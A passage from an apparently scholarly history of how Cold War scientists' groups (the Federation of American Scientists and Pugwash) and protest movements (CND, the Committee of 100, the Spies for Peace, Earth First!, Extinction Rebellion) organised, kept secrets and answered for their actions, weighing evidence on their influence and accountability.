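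In *Our History*, the Federation of American Scientists calls itself "instrumental" in the Act's passage, and APS, the American physicists' society, gives the scientists similar credit. Both groups have an interest in crediting scientists, but the sequence of events supports their account fairly well. The president and the project's leaders backed the first bill, the scientists attacked it in public, and within two months the president had dropped it. McMahon's ambition and a general unease about military control in peacetime must also have helped.

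The federation also wanted international control of atomic energy, which Franck and colleagues had thought the only real protection, but it failed to get it. One reason it had more success against the May-Johnson bill is that the bill threatened scientists' own careers and liberty. This made the free-rider problem weaker than it would be for a campaign whose benefits went to everyone. International control offered scientists no comparable private benefit. It also needed Stalin's agreement, which the federation could not secure by organising in the United States.

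The campaign was much more accountable than the secret memoranda. Legislators knew who was lobbying them and why, and could call both sides to hearings. Newspapers could print replies to the campaign. The federation's members could argue with its leaders or leave without losing their livelihoods. The campaign's weakness was that much of the technical evidence remained classified, so a citizen who doubted what a physicist said about the bomb could not check it. The disagreement among famous physicists offered some protection, because it showed the public that knowing how to build a bomb did not settle who should control it.

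### Pugwash: conferences by invitation

By the mid-1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific was much larger than its designers expected, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. In London on 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories warned that the future of the human race was in doubt and called on scientists from East and West to meet.

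Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 at the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. The meetings that followed became the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how they worked. A small Continuing Committee chose the participants, topics and venues. Scientists came as individuals and debated in private, and a statement published afterwards gave the main findings and recommendations. The committee also sent proceedings and a newsletter, about 850 copies, to participants, heads of state and other interested people.

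People attended Pugwash conferences by invitation and could not join as members. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a person became a "Pugwashite" by attending a conference, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. The committee often relied on word-of-mouth recommendations. About 430 scientists had attended at least once by 1967. Kraft and Sachse call the organisation "avowedly elitist" because its main strategy was to connect leading scientists with people in government.

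Pugwash members' shared identity rested on science. The leaders maintained that scientists had a common language and could put national loyalties aside in discussion. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project and became Pugwash's long-serving secretary general, said that participants represented "nobody but ourselves". Kraft and Sachse think the leaders knew that this was largely an ideal. In practice participants often argued along national lines, but the ideal gave them a reason to keep meeting. The historian John Krige adds in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that calling oneself a socially responsible scientist implies that one's opponents are not. Some of the physicists who built hydrogen bombs believed just as sincerely that they were preventing a war.

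Pugwash was less open about its funding than about its aims. Eaton paid for three of the first five conferences, but many Americans came to see him as pro-Soviet, and the committee cut its ties with him to protect its reputation for neutrality. Later private donors usually preferred to remain anonymous. From the 1960s, the host country's national science academy paid for each conference. Pugwash held its talks in private and concealed some of its funders, but the participants' identities were known, and it was never a clandestine group.

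### The 1963 test ban

The best documentary evidence on Pugwash's influence concerns underground nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Western governments wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet soil, which Moscow resisted. In September 1962, scientists at the tenth Pugwash conference, in London, discussed using sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", as a partial solution. These could record tremors inside the Soviet Union without foreign staff.

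The idea quickly reached Kennedy and Khrushchev. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy agreed with Khrushchev that the conference had produced interesting suggestions, and credited the best of them to two British scientists, Bullard and Penney. He thought these suggestions deserved "intensive development", although his own scientists believed that many more stations were needed than Khrushchev had offered.

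The two leaders then disagreed about what the scientists had settled. Khrushchev described the black box as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. In a letter late in 1962, Kennedy denied this and said he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal that some American scientists had discussed. One danger of unofficial talks is that a government can treat a private person's remark as a concession by the other side.

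A later Western message to Khrushchev described the remaining gap on automatic stations as fairly narrow. But the West still wanted seven inspections a year, down from about twenty, while Khrushchev offered three, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, so it did not need the stations.

These letters prove that an idea could pass from a Pugwash meeting to two heads of government within months, but not that Pugwash brought about the treaty. Declassified documents at the National Security Archive show American negotiators worrying about world opinion, pressure from allies and the spread of nuclear weapons. Pugwash may also have contributed by helping scientists establish how harmful fallout was. Krige notes that even the State Department's short history of the treaty credits public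 concern about fallout, but mass campaigns and the press did much to create that concern.

### The missile defence treaty and after

Pugwash's defenders most often cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists had come to believe that such defences would make war more likely. If one side built them, the other could respond by building enough extra warheads to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only the enemy missiles that survived.

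The political scientist Matthew Evangelista worked in the Soviet archives and argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Pugwash scientists carried this reasoning to Moscow. Rani tested his evidence step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (2022), a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum. There is good evidence that minds changed. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who knew him credited informal meetings in between. Those meetings took place outside the main conferences but depended on contacts made through them.

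The change's effect on policy is much harder to show. Soviet scientists had access to the country's leader, Leonid Brezhnev, but there is little direct evidence that they used it to argue against missile defences. Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have concluded that the defences would not work, in which case they gave up little by signing. Or they may still have had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believes, in which case the scientists' argument probably mattered a great deal. One reader questioned how these even odds could support Rani's conclusion that such talks can have very large effects. Another warned against judging unofficial diplomacy by its most famous success.

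Soviet participants claimed far more. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) reproduces parts of a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he said had grown out of Pugwash proposals, including the test ban, the missile defence treaty and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But he was trying to persuade his government to keep supporting the group, so he had a strong reason to overstate its influence. Evangelista lists other causes of Soviet-American cooperation, such as the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and popular protest in the United States.

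Evangelista also observes that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. In the 1980s, for example, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose first arms control initiative was a halt to Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. If Evangelista is right, private persuasion works best where a few people make the decisions and the public has the least say.

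Historians may never settle how much Pugwash achieved. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) counts the privacy of the meetings among the main obstacles to research. Privacy helped participants speak freely, but it has also made it difficult to check the claims of admirers and of critics who think Pugwash achieved almost nothing.

### Who could question Pugwash?

Even so, the case for holding these talks in private is strong. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy with each other. A Soviet scientist who publicly criticised his government's weapons would have risked his career or worse, and a Western scientist who spoke of peace could expect to be accused of communism. Officials could not easily explore ideas, because the other side might hold them to anything they said, but unofficial participants could try out a proposal and drop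 it. Rotblat described Pugwash in 1967 as a channel "through which ideas could be ventilated before they were taken up officially". The head of the Soviet delegation would have found it far harder to let Americans persuade him with reporters in the room.

Critics accused governments of using the meetings. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff analysis of Pugwash, and Pugwash's harshest opponents called it a communist front. The suspicion had some basis. Kraft and colleagues report that China and Czechoslovakia vetted their delegates for political reliability, gave them instructions and debriefed them afterwards. The Soviet government hoped early on to use the conferences for propaganda, and Evangelista identified one Soviet participant as a KGB agent.

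Western participants were not wholly independent either. Some Americans kept in close touch with the White House, partly because this made the Soviets take them more seriously. The State Department at times forbade members of an official advisory board to hold separate meetings with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. Krige points out that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, would have said much the same whether he attended as an official or as a private citizen.

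Pugwash's defenders can reply that links to governments were essential to its purpose. A Soviet physicist with no connection to the Kremlin would have been freer to speak, but nobody in power would have heard what he learned. Krige found no evidence that other participants were misled into believing the Chinese delegates spoke only for themselves. The committee could also resist pressure. In 1969 it rejected the Czechoslovak group's plea not to discuss the Soviet invasion of their country, although this ended the group's participation.

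The charge of unaccountability is harder to answer. The Continuing Committee had no membership that could vote it out, and anyone who challenged it depended on it for their next invitation. The public saw a statement of conclusions but not the arguments behind them, and often did not know who had paid for the meetings. Real power over Pugwash lay with governments and the academies linked to them, which could withhold money or delegates. China stopped taking part in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test. Pugwash therefore answered mainly to states, including the nuclear powers it wanted to restrain.

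This may have affected what participants were willing to propose. Japanese scientists wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, as the 1955 manifesto had seemed to promise, and objected in the 1960s when American and Soviet delegates treated deterrence as the starting point. Some saw this as a betrayal. Pugwash had no power to make treaties, and American senators debated the 1963 and 1972 agreements in public before approving them, so voters could judge what the governments had signed. But voters had no comparable chance to weigh the Japanese case for abolition against the compromise the conferences had adopted.

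## British nuclear disarmament: mass protest, open lawbreaking and a secret group

Pugwash chose the scientists who attended its meetings, but anyone could join the British campaign against nuclear weapons that took off in 1958. The campaigners wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whether or not other countries did the same, a policy known as unilateral disarmament. They disagreed about methods. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held legal marches and lobbied the Labour Party. The Committee of 100 broke the law openly and named its organisers publicly. In 1963 a few of the Committee's members formed the Spies for Peace, a secret group that broke into a government bunker and published what it found.

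### CND's leaders and their supporters

According to the online archive Connexions, CND's founders planned a campaign by eminent people who would work through the Labour Party and lobby the government, rather than a mass movement. Several had come from a campaign against capital punishment, as ZNetwork's *Collins vs Russell* notes. An older body that opposed nuclear tests, with 115 local groups by its own count, dissolved itself into CND. But *‘If at first you don’t succeed ...’* (Bulkeley, Goodwin and colleagues, 1981) reports that only two members of its national committee got seats on the new executive, because the founders wanted more prominent people. The founders chose John Collins, an Anglican canon, as chairman, and supporters had not voted for any of these leaders.

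CND's supporters disagreed with its executive from the start. Five thousand people came to its first rally, in London on 17 February 1958. The executive had told the press that it wanted a negotiated end to nuclear tests, but the audience cheered loudest for speakers who condemned the bomb outright, and CND adopted unilateral disarmament soon afterwards.

The march that made CND famous was the idea of the Direct Action Committee, a separate, small group that believed in Gandhi's methods. The committee planned a 52-mile walk from London to the nuclear weapons research centre at Aldermaston. About 4,000 people set off at Easter 1958, and 10,000 attended the closing rally. CND's leaders reluctantly endorsed a second march, but banned political banners and told marchers not to "wear anything that will distract the attention of the world". By 1961 the closing rally drew an estimated 150,000 people.

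CND still had no formal membership in the spring of 1963, so people could join by turning up. The anarchist writer Charles Radcliffe, who had belonged to several CND groups in the north of England, thought this openness was its best feature, because anarchists, pacifists and Marxists could all take part on their own terms. He believed CND's leaders had not introduced membership because they feared Labour would forbid its own members to belong to a rival organisation. He expected them to introduce it soon and use it to expel dissenters.

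The German-born sociologist Robert Michels would probably have expected this too. In *Political Parties* (1911), which drew heavily on the German Social Democrats, he argued that even organisations committed to democracy drift towards rule by a few. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". A large organisation cannot settle everything at mass meetings, so it appoints officials. The officials gain expertise, control information and run the newspaper, while most members lack the time or the wish to challenge them. Eventually the leaders care more about preserving the organisation and their own positions than about its original aims.

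Much of CND's history fits this description. In March 1959 its conference rejected a motion approving civil disobedience at a rocket base, by 109 votes to 77, but only after the leaders had threatened to resign together if it passed. The 1960 conference voted for Britain to leave NATO, but the leaders largely ignored the vote. The 1962 conference backed industrial action against the bomb, but according to Radcliffe the executive equivocated for so long that two of its members resigned in protest. Later that year CND issued a policy statement that seemed to accept that the two superpowers would keep their weapons. Many supporters were angry, but *Sanity*, CND's usually open newspaper, printed nothing about the dispute. Radcliffe also described a local group whose committee made every policy decision and then put it to a public meeting, which could reject the committee's motions but not replace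 them.

The "drift" is harder to find. A few self-appointed people ran CND from its first day, and supporters later won some important arguments, including the one over unilateral disarmament. By 1960 the conference had also ruled that people could take part in direct action and still belong to CND. Because CND had no membership, its leaders were hard to replace but had little power to discipline anyone. At Easter 1963 they could not stop hundreds of marchers from leaving the official route.

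Most of this evidence comes from the leaders' opponents. Bulkeley and colleagues wrote for a Trotskyist journal, and Radcliffe wanted to win CND's supporters over to anarchism. A defender of the executive could say it was protecting the alliance with Labour, the most realistic route to a change of policy. That route also depended on oligarchy. Labour's conference voted for unilateral disarmament in 1960 largely because a few trade unions had changed sides. One union leader, Frank Cousins, cast as many votes as all the local parties combined. Labour's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, refused to accept the decision, several unions changed back, and the 1961 conference reversed it by three to one.

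### Why people marched

In *Middle Class Radicalism* (1968), the sociologist Frank Parkin asked what supporters gained from a campaign that had so little effect on policy. He used questionnaires from 1965 and 1966. According to Sedgwick's *They're Talking About Me* (1968), the questionnaires covered several hundred people in 42 CND branches, and only 44 of those people were workers.

Parkin distinguished instrumental politics, which aims at a concrete result, from expressive politics, in which people gain satisfaction from standing up for their values. He thought middle-class supporters of CND engaged mainly in the expressive kind. He described involvement in CND as often "a capsule statement" of a person's views on many unrelated issues (quoted in Morrison, 1986, *Cycles of Protest in the Post-War British Peace Movement*). He also found that supporters were active in many other groups, which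 counts against the theory that mass movements attract isolated people.

If Parkin was right, the free-rider problem was less serious for CND than Olson's argument suggests, because people who stayed at home missed the satisfaction of having marched. But supporters who marched to express their values would also be easy to lose, because another cause could express those values just as well. Many young campaigners did move on to protest against the Vietnam War in the mid-1960s.

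Sedgwick thought Parkin's own data supported the opposite conclusion. Respondents from both classes wanted the state to take over all major industries, raise unemployment benefit substantially and give trade unions more legal protection. To Sedgwick, they sounded like ordinary left-wingers with practical aims. The young supporters also seemed to have joined CND before working out their wider political views, so joining could hardly have summed up those views. Sedgwick had a stake in the dispute, since he belonged to a socialist group that Parkin had accused of half-hearted support for CND.

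The timing of the survey is a more serious weakness. By 1965 CND was, in Sedgwick's words, "hardly more than a rump". People who stay with a campaign after it has lost most of its influence are more likely to value protest for its own sake, and many who had marched in 1960 to change Labour's policy had probably left. The survey is decent evidence about those who remained, but much weaker evidence of why 150,000 people came to a rally in 1961. Parkin's interpretation annoyed campaigners for a long time, and Anderson (1989) observed in *In Their Own Words* that people were still writing books to attack it two decades later.

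### The Committee of 100 and the courts

Organisers of illegal sit-downs risked prison. Before a protest at the Harrington rocket base in January 1960, seven of the Direct Action Committee's organisers went to prison for two months for refusing to promise to keep the peace. Later that year Ralph Schoenman, a young American in Britain, proposed a committee of a hundred named people who would all take responsibility for civil disobedience. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, then CND's president, invited a hundred people to join, including well-known actors, artists and writers. According to Carroll's *Danger! Official Secret* (2010), they hoped that so many names would deter the police from singling out individuals, because the authorities would have to prosecute a crowd of celebrities or explain why they had picked on only a few.

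Collins called the new committee "the greatest possible mistake", and Russell soon resigned as president of CND. Many of the hundred did little more than lend their names. The novelist Doris Lessing and the playwright John Osborne attended only the first meeting, in October 1960.

The Committee recruited by pledge. For its first protest it set out to collect 2,000 promises to sit down. This helps with the free-rider problem, because each person knows that many others have made the same commitment and that they are unlikely to face the police almost alone. Bulkeley and colleagues give figures for the main actions of 1961:

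| Date | Action | People taking part | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February | Sit-down at the Ministry of Defence | 1,200 | 0 |
| 29 April | Sit-down near Parliament | Over 2,000 | 862 |
| 17 September | Protest in Trafalgar Square | About 12,000 | 1,314 |
| 9 December | Sit-downs at military bases and elsewhere | About 2,200 | About 850 |

At first, prosecution helped the Committee recruit. Before the September protest the police arrested 36 of its leaders, and 32 of them went to prison for a month after refusing to promise good behaviour. A court sentenced Russell, who was 89, to two months, but after an outcry it cut the sentence to a week. The authorities banned the gathering in Trafalgar Square, but far more people came than before. The Committee then took on 51 new members to replace those who had dropped out.

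In December the Committee asked much more of its supporters, calling on them to walk onto Wethersfield, an American air base in Essex. It hoped 50,000 would come. The government fenced the base and sent 5,000 air force personnel and 900 police. The day before the protest, police arrested six leading members under the Official Secrets Act, the law that protects state secrets and restricted sites. About 600 people sat down at Wethersfield. In February 1962 a court sentenced five of the six to eighteen months in prison and the other to a year. The hundred names did not protect them, because prosecutors chose just six members to charge.

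Recruitment for illegal protest then declined. A sit-down at a Scottish submarine base in June 1962 led to fewer than half as many arrests as one there the year before. The Committee wanted 7,000 pledges for a large London sit-down in September, but it had about 3,900 a week beforehand and cancelled the protest.

The long sentences probably contributed, but turnout was already low in December, two months before the trial. Sit-downs had also lost their novelty, and Labour had just abandoned unilateral disarmament. The legal Easter march of 1962 was as large as the previous year's, which suggests that sympathy for the cause held up better than willingness to go to prison. Morrison attributes the decline to tactics that became harder on participants while the movement won no policy changes to make up for it.

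People who stayed with the Committee seem to have wanted to do more than express their values. Carroll (2011) interviewed 24 former members for *'Fill the jails'*, and they recalled wanting to challenge the authorities rather than petition them. The interviews took place decades later, and the people willing to talk may have been the most committed. By the end of 1962, however, members could not agree on what kind of challenge to make.

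### The secret bunker

In February 1963 a group of dissatisfied members circulated a pamphlet called *Beyond Counting Arses*. It mocked the Committee for measuring success by how many people were arrested at sit-down protests, and proposed publishing the state's secret preparations for war. It said the Official Secrets Act did little to stop foreign spies and served "to keep the facts from the people of this country".

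Walter (1988), a member of the group, wrote the fullest account of what happened next and first published it anonymously. Carroll later interviewed four other participants, whose memories mostly agree with Walter's.

On 16 February four men followed a tip about an underground site near Reading and found an entrance at the village of Warren Row. They went through a boiler house and down a staircase into a large office complex, grabbed some papers and fled because a maintenance man was due. They had found Regional Seat of Government 6, one of a network of bunkers from which officials planned to rule the country after a nuclear attack. The bunker was a short walk from the route of the Easter march.

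The wider group met four days later. Most wanted to produce an anonymous pamphlet. A few objected, either because they wanted to remain an open pressure group within the Committee rather than become a secret cell outside it, or because they thought the police were bound to catch them. The objectors left, as did one of the raiders, a nineteen-year-old who feared he would have a breakdown and endanger the others. The eight who remained became the Spies for Peace.

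Four men returned at night on 23 February, picked the lock and spent several hours photographing signs, tracing maps and copying documents. They took only papers that had duplicates, so that nobody would notice anything missing. The group kept no minutes and wore gloves to handle the paper, envelopes and stamps. They met on Monday evenings, at the same time as the Committee's London working group, because they assumed the police would be watching that meeting. Members told each other as little as possible about their own tasks. Four sympathisers gave £95 in total after seeing a typescript, which the group then burned. The group threw the typewriter into a river and posted copies of the pamphlet to themselves to look like any other recipients.

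On 10 April they posted 3,000 copies of *Danger! Official Secret RSG-6* to campaigners, newspapers, politicians and the bunker's designated staff. The pamphlet gave the locations and telephone numbers of the known bunkers, named the main staff of RSG-6, and described two recent exercises in which the system had performed disastrously. It also revealed that the bunkers had not been used during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October.

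The government asked newspapers to suppress the story, but by Saturday it led almost all of them. Several hundred marchers went to Warren Row and surrounded the entrance, although CND's marshals tried to turn them back. Supporters had distributed an estimated 10,000 reprints and 30,000 summary leaflets by Easter Monday. Police raided about twenty people in London but never charged anyone over the break-in or the original pamphlet.

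### Should protesters hide?

Many in the Committee believed that nonviolent protest had to be open. Gandhi had taught that people who break an unjust law should do so publicly and accept the punishment, which shows opponents that they are sincere. The American theorist Gene Sharp later added practical reasons in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that secrecy arises from fear and spreads it, and that it keeps a movement small because members can admit only people they already trust. A movement that announces its plans also has less to fear from informers.

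The Spies replied that the state's secrecy left them no choice. If they had announced their plan, the police could have seized the pamphlet before anyone read it. They also had the recent example of two Oxford students who had been easy to identify. In 1958 the students wrote an unsigned article in a student magazine about British spying on Soviet radio signals. The police raided the magazine's office and traced the students, who went to prison for three months.

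The argument for openness is stronger for a sit-down than for a leak. A sit-down depends on people seeing it, and arrests can draw more attention to it, as they did in September 1961. A leak achieves most of its purpose once the information is public, and arresting the leakers adds little. The Wethersfield sentences had also made the risk of prison plain. Hugh Court, a Committee member in Sussex, feared a long separation from his family, so he copied the pamphlet in a barn, distributed it at night and hid the original behind pictures in his house.

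Russell said that the Spies had "performed a public service". Collins attacked them on television, and CND officials tore the page about the bunker out of copies of *Sanity*. By the end of April leaders of the movement had come to approve of the pamphlet, but they asked the Spies to give themselves up, which Walter called idiotic. In May activists who had broken into another bunker, at Dover, took the papers they found to the editor of the pacifist paper *Peace News* and the National Committee's secretary. Both had praised the Spies at Easter, but they destroyed the papers and rebuked the activists.

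The Spies' secrecy nevertheless helped the public to hold the government to account. Ministers had secretly planned how to govern the country after a nuclear war, so voters could not question the plan. The pamphlet gave Parliament and the press specific facts to ask about, and in September an official report described the system to the public in detail for the first time. Readers could go to Warren Row and see the bunker for themselves, so they did not have to trust the anonymous Spies.

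Some of the information was already available. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said that people had long known such headquarters existed, and Walter later found that the *Daily Mail* had described the system in 1961. The pamphlet mainly added the exact locations, the names and the failed exercises. Carroll believes that the episode damaged trust in politicians but admits that this is hard to show. When pollsters asked Londoners that April who was to blame for the affair, 37% named the government and half did not know.

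Nobody could hold the Spies to account in the same way. They planted a false hint that a bunker worker had leaked the information, and officials then put many innocent people connected with the system through unpleasant interrogations. The people interrogated could not confront the Spies or ask why they had published staff names.

The members kept one another's secret for decades. History Workshop's *Spies for Peace* names four who eventually became publicly known: Nicolas Walter, Ruth Walter, Ken Weller and Mike Lesser. The members never fully agreed on who had belonged. Walter counted only the eight who stayed after the February meeting, which excluded the nineteen-year-old who had entered the bunker and spent much of his life expecting a knock on the door. Another member would have counted anyone prosecutors could have charged with obtaining and publishing the information, which made at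 least ten.

The group re-formed in August 1963 and broke into other sites over the next year, but found little worth publishing. Meanwhile, some Glasgow activists who admired *Beyond Counting Arses* began issuing leaflets under the name Scots Against War, advising readers how to obstruct and subvert the "Warfare State". Between 1963 and 1966, saboteurs in Scotland started several fires at two naval bases and wrecked civil defence and army offices.

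## Earth First! and Extinction Rebellion: hidden cells and open arrest

Two later movements that feared ecological collapse faced the same choice between naming their organisers, as the Committee of 100 had, and hiding them, as the Spies for Peace had. Earth First!, founded in the American Southwest in 1980, became known for sabotage by people who concealed their identities. Extinction Rebellion (XR), which began in Britain in 2018, asked thousands of supporters to let the police arrest them under their own names. Both came to describe themselves as having no leaders or formal members, which made it hard to say who was accountable for what.

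### Earth First! and the expected collapse

In the late 1970s Dave Foreman was the chief Washington lobbyist for the Wilderness Society, a mainstream conservation group. The US Forest Service was deciding how much of 62 million acres of roadless national forest to protect. Conservation groups asked for only about half because they wanted to keep their allies in Congress. The Forest Service protected 15 million acres and opened 36 million to development. Foreman concluded that compromise had failed, and in April 1980 he and four friends founded Earth First! after a week's camping in the Mexican desert.

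Lee (1995), in *Earth First!*, shows that the early group was more conventional than its reputation suggests. It had formal members and a twelve-person committee, the Circle of Darkness, which set policy and whose members had to be willing to be named in public. It also had a secret panel of eight advisers who were involved with moderate conservation groups. This was an unusual kind of closed advocacy, in which people from respectable organisations privately advised a radical one. Foreman later said that the panel did not last long, and implied that it achieved little.

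The first members were mostly experienced conservationists who knew one another through work, much as the atomic scientists had. Publicity then brought in strangers. In March 1981, 75 members held a noisy protest at Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona while five others unrolled a 300-foot strip of black plastic down its face so that the dam looked cracked. Attendance at the annual gathering grew from about 60 in 1980 to between 400 and 500 in 1988. Members bought T-shirts and calendars that showed they belonged, and Foreman recalled that for many of them "the tribal belonging became the main thing".

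Lee argues that Earth First! was a millenarian movement. She starts from the historian Norman Cohn, who defined such movements by their hope of a salvation that is imminent, total, collective, earthly and miraculous. Later scholars dropped the requirement of a miracle so that the term could cover political movements. Earth First! members expected industrial civilisation to destroy itself soon, though they gave no date. They also expected a "biological meltdown" that would wipe out a third to a half of all species. They saw themselves as the few people who understood this and could save enough wilderness for life to recover. Some spoke of having "the wilderness gene", and an early newsletter called them "emissaries in the final drama". Members believed that those who survived the collapse might live in small communities in balance with nature.

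Earth First! set itself apart from other environmentalists through its belief that all species have equal worth, which its members called biocentrism. Ordinary environmentalists protected nature for the sake of people, so Earth First! thought their motive was wrong even when they saved forests it also wanted to protect. The founders wrote in their statement of principles that political compromise had "no place in the defense of Earth".

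### The split of 1990

By the late 1980s the movement had two factions, which Lee calls apocalyptic and millenarian. In her terms, apocalyptics care about the catastrophe and what people must do before it, while millenarians also expect a better society afterwards. Foreman's apocalyptic faction had come to believe that human nature would not change, so it saw little point in educating the public and wanted to save as much wilderness as it could before the crash. The millenarian faction was strongest in northern California, where its leaders were Mike Roselle, one of the five founders, and Judi Bari, a former union organiser. They believed that people could change and that environmental destruction was bound up with social injustice. Bari wanted loggers as allies, and in 1990 she renounced tree spiking, a form of sabotage that could injure sawmill workers.

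The factions fought mainly over the movement's newspaper. Foreman had retired as its editor, but his friends ran it and filled it with articles on conservation biology. The Californians wanted it to cover protests and social justice. At the 1990 gathering, about forty activists met the staff and agreed to set up a committee to monitor the paper. Foreman announced in August that he wanted "a no-fault divorce" from the movement, and the four staff members resigned in September.

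*Split in Earth First* (1990), published in the anarchist paper Fifth Estate, gave a simpler explanation at the time, that the main disagreement was over whether radical environmentalism could succeed without supporting social justice. People can disagree about that without having different ideas of the end of the world. George Sessions, in *Book Review* (1996), complained that Lee's categories led to "bizarre distortions" and gross oversimplification. He was hardly neutral, since he had co-written a standard book on deep ecology, the philosophy closest to Earth First!'s beliefs. Lee did not invent the religious language, however. Pike, in *For the Wild*, quotes Foreman calling sabotage "a form of worship towards the Earth" and himself "a religious warrior".

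Lee's prediction that the apocalyptic faction would pose the greater danger to the state has not held up well. She reasoned that its members gave human life no special status and no longer belonged to a movement that the police could watch. But by her own account they were publishing a conservation journal and planning networks of nature reserves, and in 1995 Foreman joined the board of the Sierra Club, the kind of mainstream group he had once left. The activists who turned to arson in the late 1990s were mostly younger anarchists and animal-rights supporters, whose politics were closer to the other faction's.

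### Sabotage by people nobody could name

Earth First! supporters called sabotage "monkeywrenching", after Edward Abbey's 1975 novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang*. The movement did not order sabotage, and its newspaper printed disclaimers. Small groups of friends chose their own targets and told as few others as possible, so one arrest could expose only a few people, as in Simmel's example of the Omladina.

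Under this arrangement, almost nobody could question the saboteurs. Other supporters could not object to a plan they had not heard about. The owner of a wrecked bulldozer might receive an anonymous explanation but could not reply to it. The movement's reputation also affected people who had nothing to do with a particular act. In May 1990 a pipe bomb exploded under Bari's car seat and permanently disabled her. The Oakland police named Bari and her passenger, the musician Darryl Cherney, as the only suspects, on the theory that they had been carrying the bomb. The authorities later dropped the case against them and never arrested anyone for planting the bomb. In 2002 a federal jury awarded $4.4 million in damages for violations of the pair's civil rights.

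Small, trusting groups were also less safe from informers than they looked. In Arizona, an FBI agent using the name Mike Tait befriended Peg Millett and, through her, a circle that had sabotaged a ski resort and the power supply to a uranium mine. Its members usually worked only with people they knew well, but they accepted the agent because he was Millett's friend. According to Lee, the FBI employed fifty agents on the case for more than two years and made over 1,300 hours of secret recordings. It had chosen this circle in the hope of implicating Foreman, whom it targeted as the best-known person in the movement. Foreman had not taken part in the sabotage and was not there when agents surrounded the saboteurs in the desert in May 1989, but he later pleaded guilty to conspiracy for distributing copies of a sabotage manual. He received probation and four others went to jail.

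Activists in the British branch of Earth First! tried to solve this problem in the early 1990s by giving sabotage a separate name, the Earth Liberation Front, so that their public campaigns could continue without being held responsible for crimes. American activists soon adopted the name. The Front had no leaders, headquarters or list of members. Anyone who followed its published guidelines could claim an attack in its name. The guidelines were to inflict economic damage on those who profited from destroying nature, explain the reasons to the public and take precautions against harming anyone. In the United States, a press office passed on anonymous claims of responsibility and defended them to reporters. The most famous attack, a set of fires at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998, caused about $12 million of damage.

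Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor who explains its conduct and can face consequences for it. The Front's press officers explained its attacks but said they did not know who had carried them out, and the people who had decided on the attacks were anonymous. Nobody could enforce the Front's guidelines either, so if a fire had killed someone, supporters could only have said that it was not a genuine action of the Front.

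The cell behind the Vail fires carried out a series of arsons between 1996 and 2001. Investigators made little progress until one of its members, Jacob Ferguson, agreed to help them and visited his old friends wearing a hidden recorder. The FBI began making arrests in December 2005. In 2007 a court in Oregon sentenced ten people, six of whom had given evidence against others. The longest sentence was thirteen years. The cell's precautions had worked against strangers, but Ferguson already knew its members and what they had done.

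### Extinction Rebellion and the use of arrest

XR grew out of a small British campaign group called Rising Up! and declared its "rebellion" in Parliament Square on 31 October 2018. It demanded that the government tell the truth about climate change, cut net carbon emissions to zero by 2025 and let a citizens' assembly decide how. The assembly's members would be randomly chosen to represent the population.

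Extinction Rebellion (XR) recruited mainly through a public talk called "Heading for Extinction and What to Do About It", which volunteers gave in village halls, churches and universities. They first presented the climate science in bleak terms and encouraged people to feel grief. They then argued that petitions and marches had failed, that mass civil disobedience had worked elsewhere, and that people in the room could join in. Listeners could sign up for a local group afterwards. The talk put the message first, whereas recruits to the Unification Church that Lofland and Stark studied often liked the members before they believed the message. Some climate scientists objected that leading figures in XR went beyond the evidence, especially when they spoke of billions of deaths.

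XR based its case for disobedience partly on a 2011 study of civil resistance by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, from which it took the claim that a movement needs the active support of only 3.5% of the population. The study dealt with resistance to authoritarian regimes, and a movement that can bring down a dictator may not be able to make a democracy rebuild its energy system, which takes decades and the cooperation of many people who never protested.

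Roger Hallam, one of XR's founders, reasoned that if enough people blocked central London, the government would have to either tolerate the blockade or arrest thousands of people and overwhelm the police and courts. He thought it might then prefer to negotiate. In April 2019 XR occupied four sites in London, and the police made 1,148 arrests. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May, and in June it made net zero by 2050 a legal target. The target was a real change, but its deadline was 25 years later than XR had demanded, and the government's own advisers had recommended it.

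### Who came to be arrested

In *A New Climate Movement?* (2020), Clare Saunders, Brian Doherty and Graeme Hayes studied the London protests of April and October 2019. They used 303 short interviews at the protests, 232 longer questionnaires and details of 213 people whom the police charged after the April protest. They compared the results with a survey of two conventional climate marches in 2009 and 2010.

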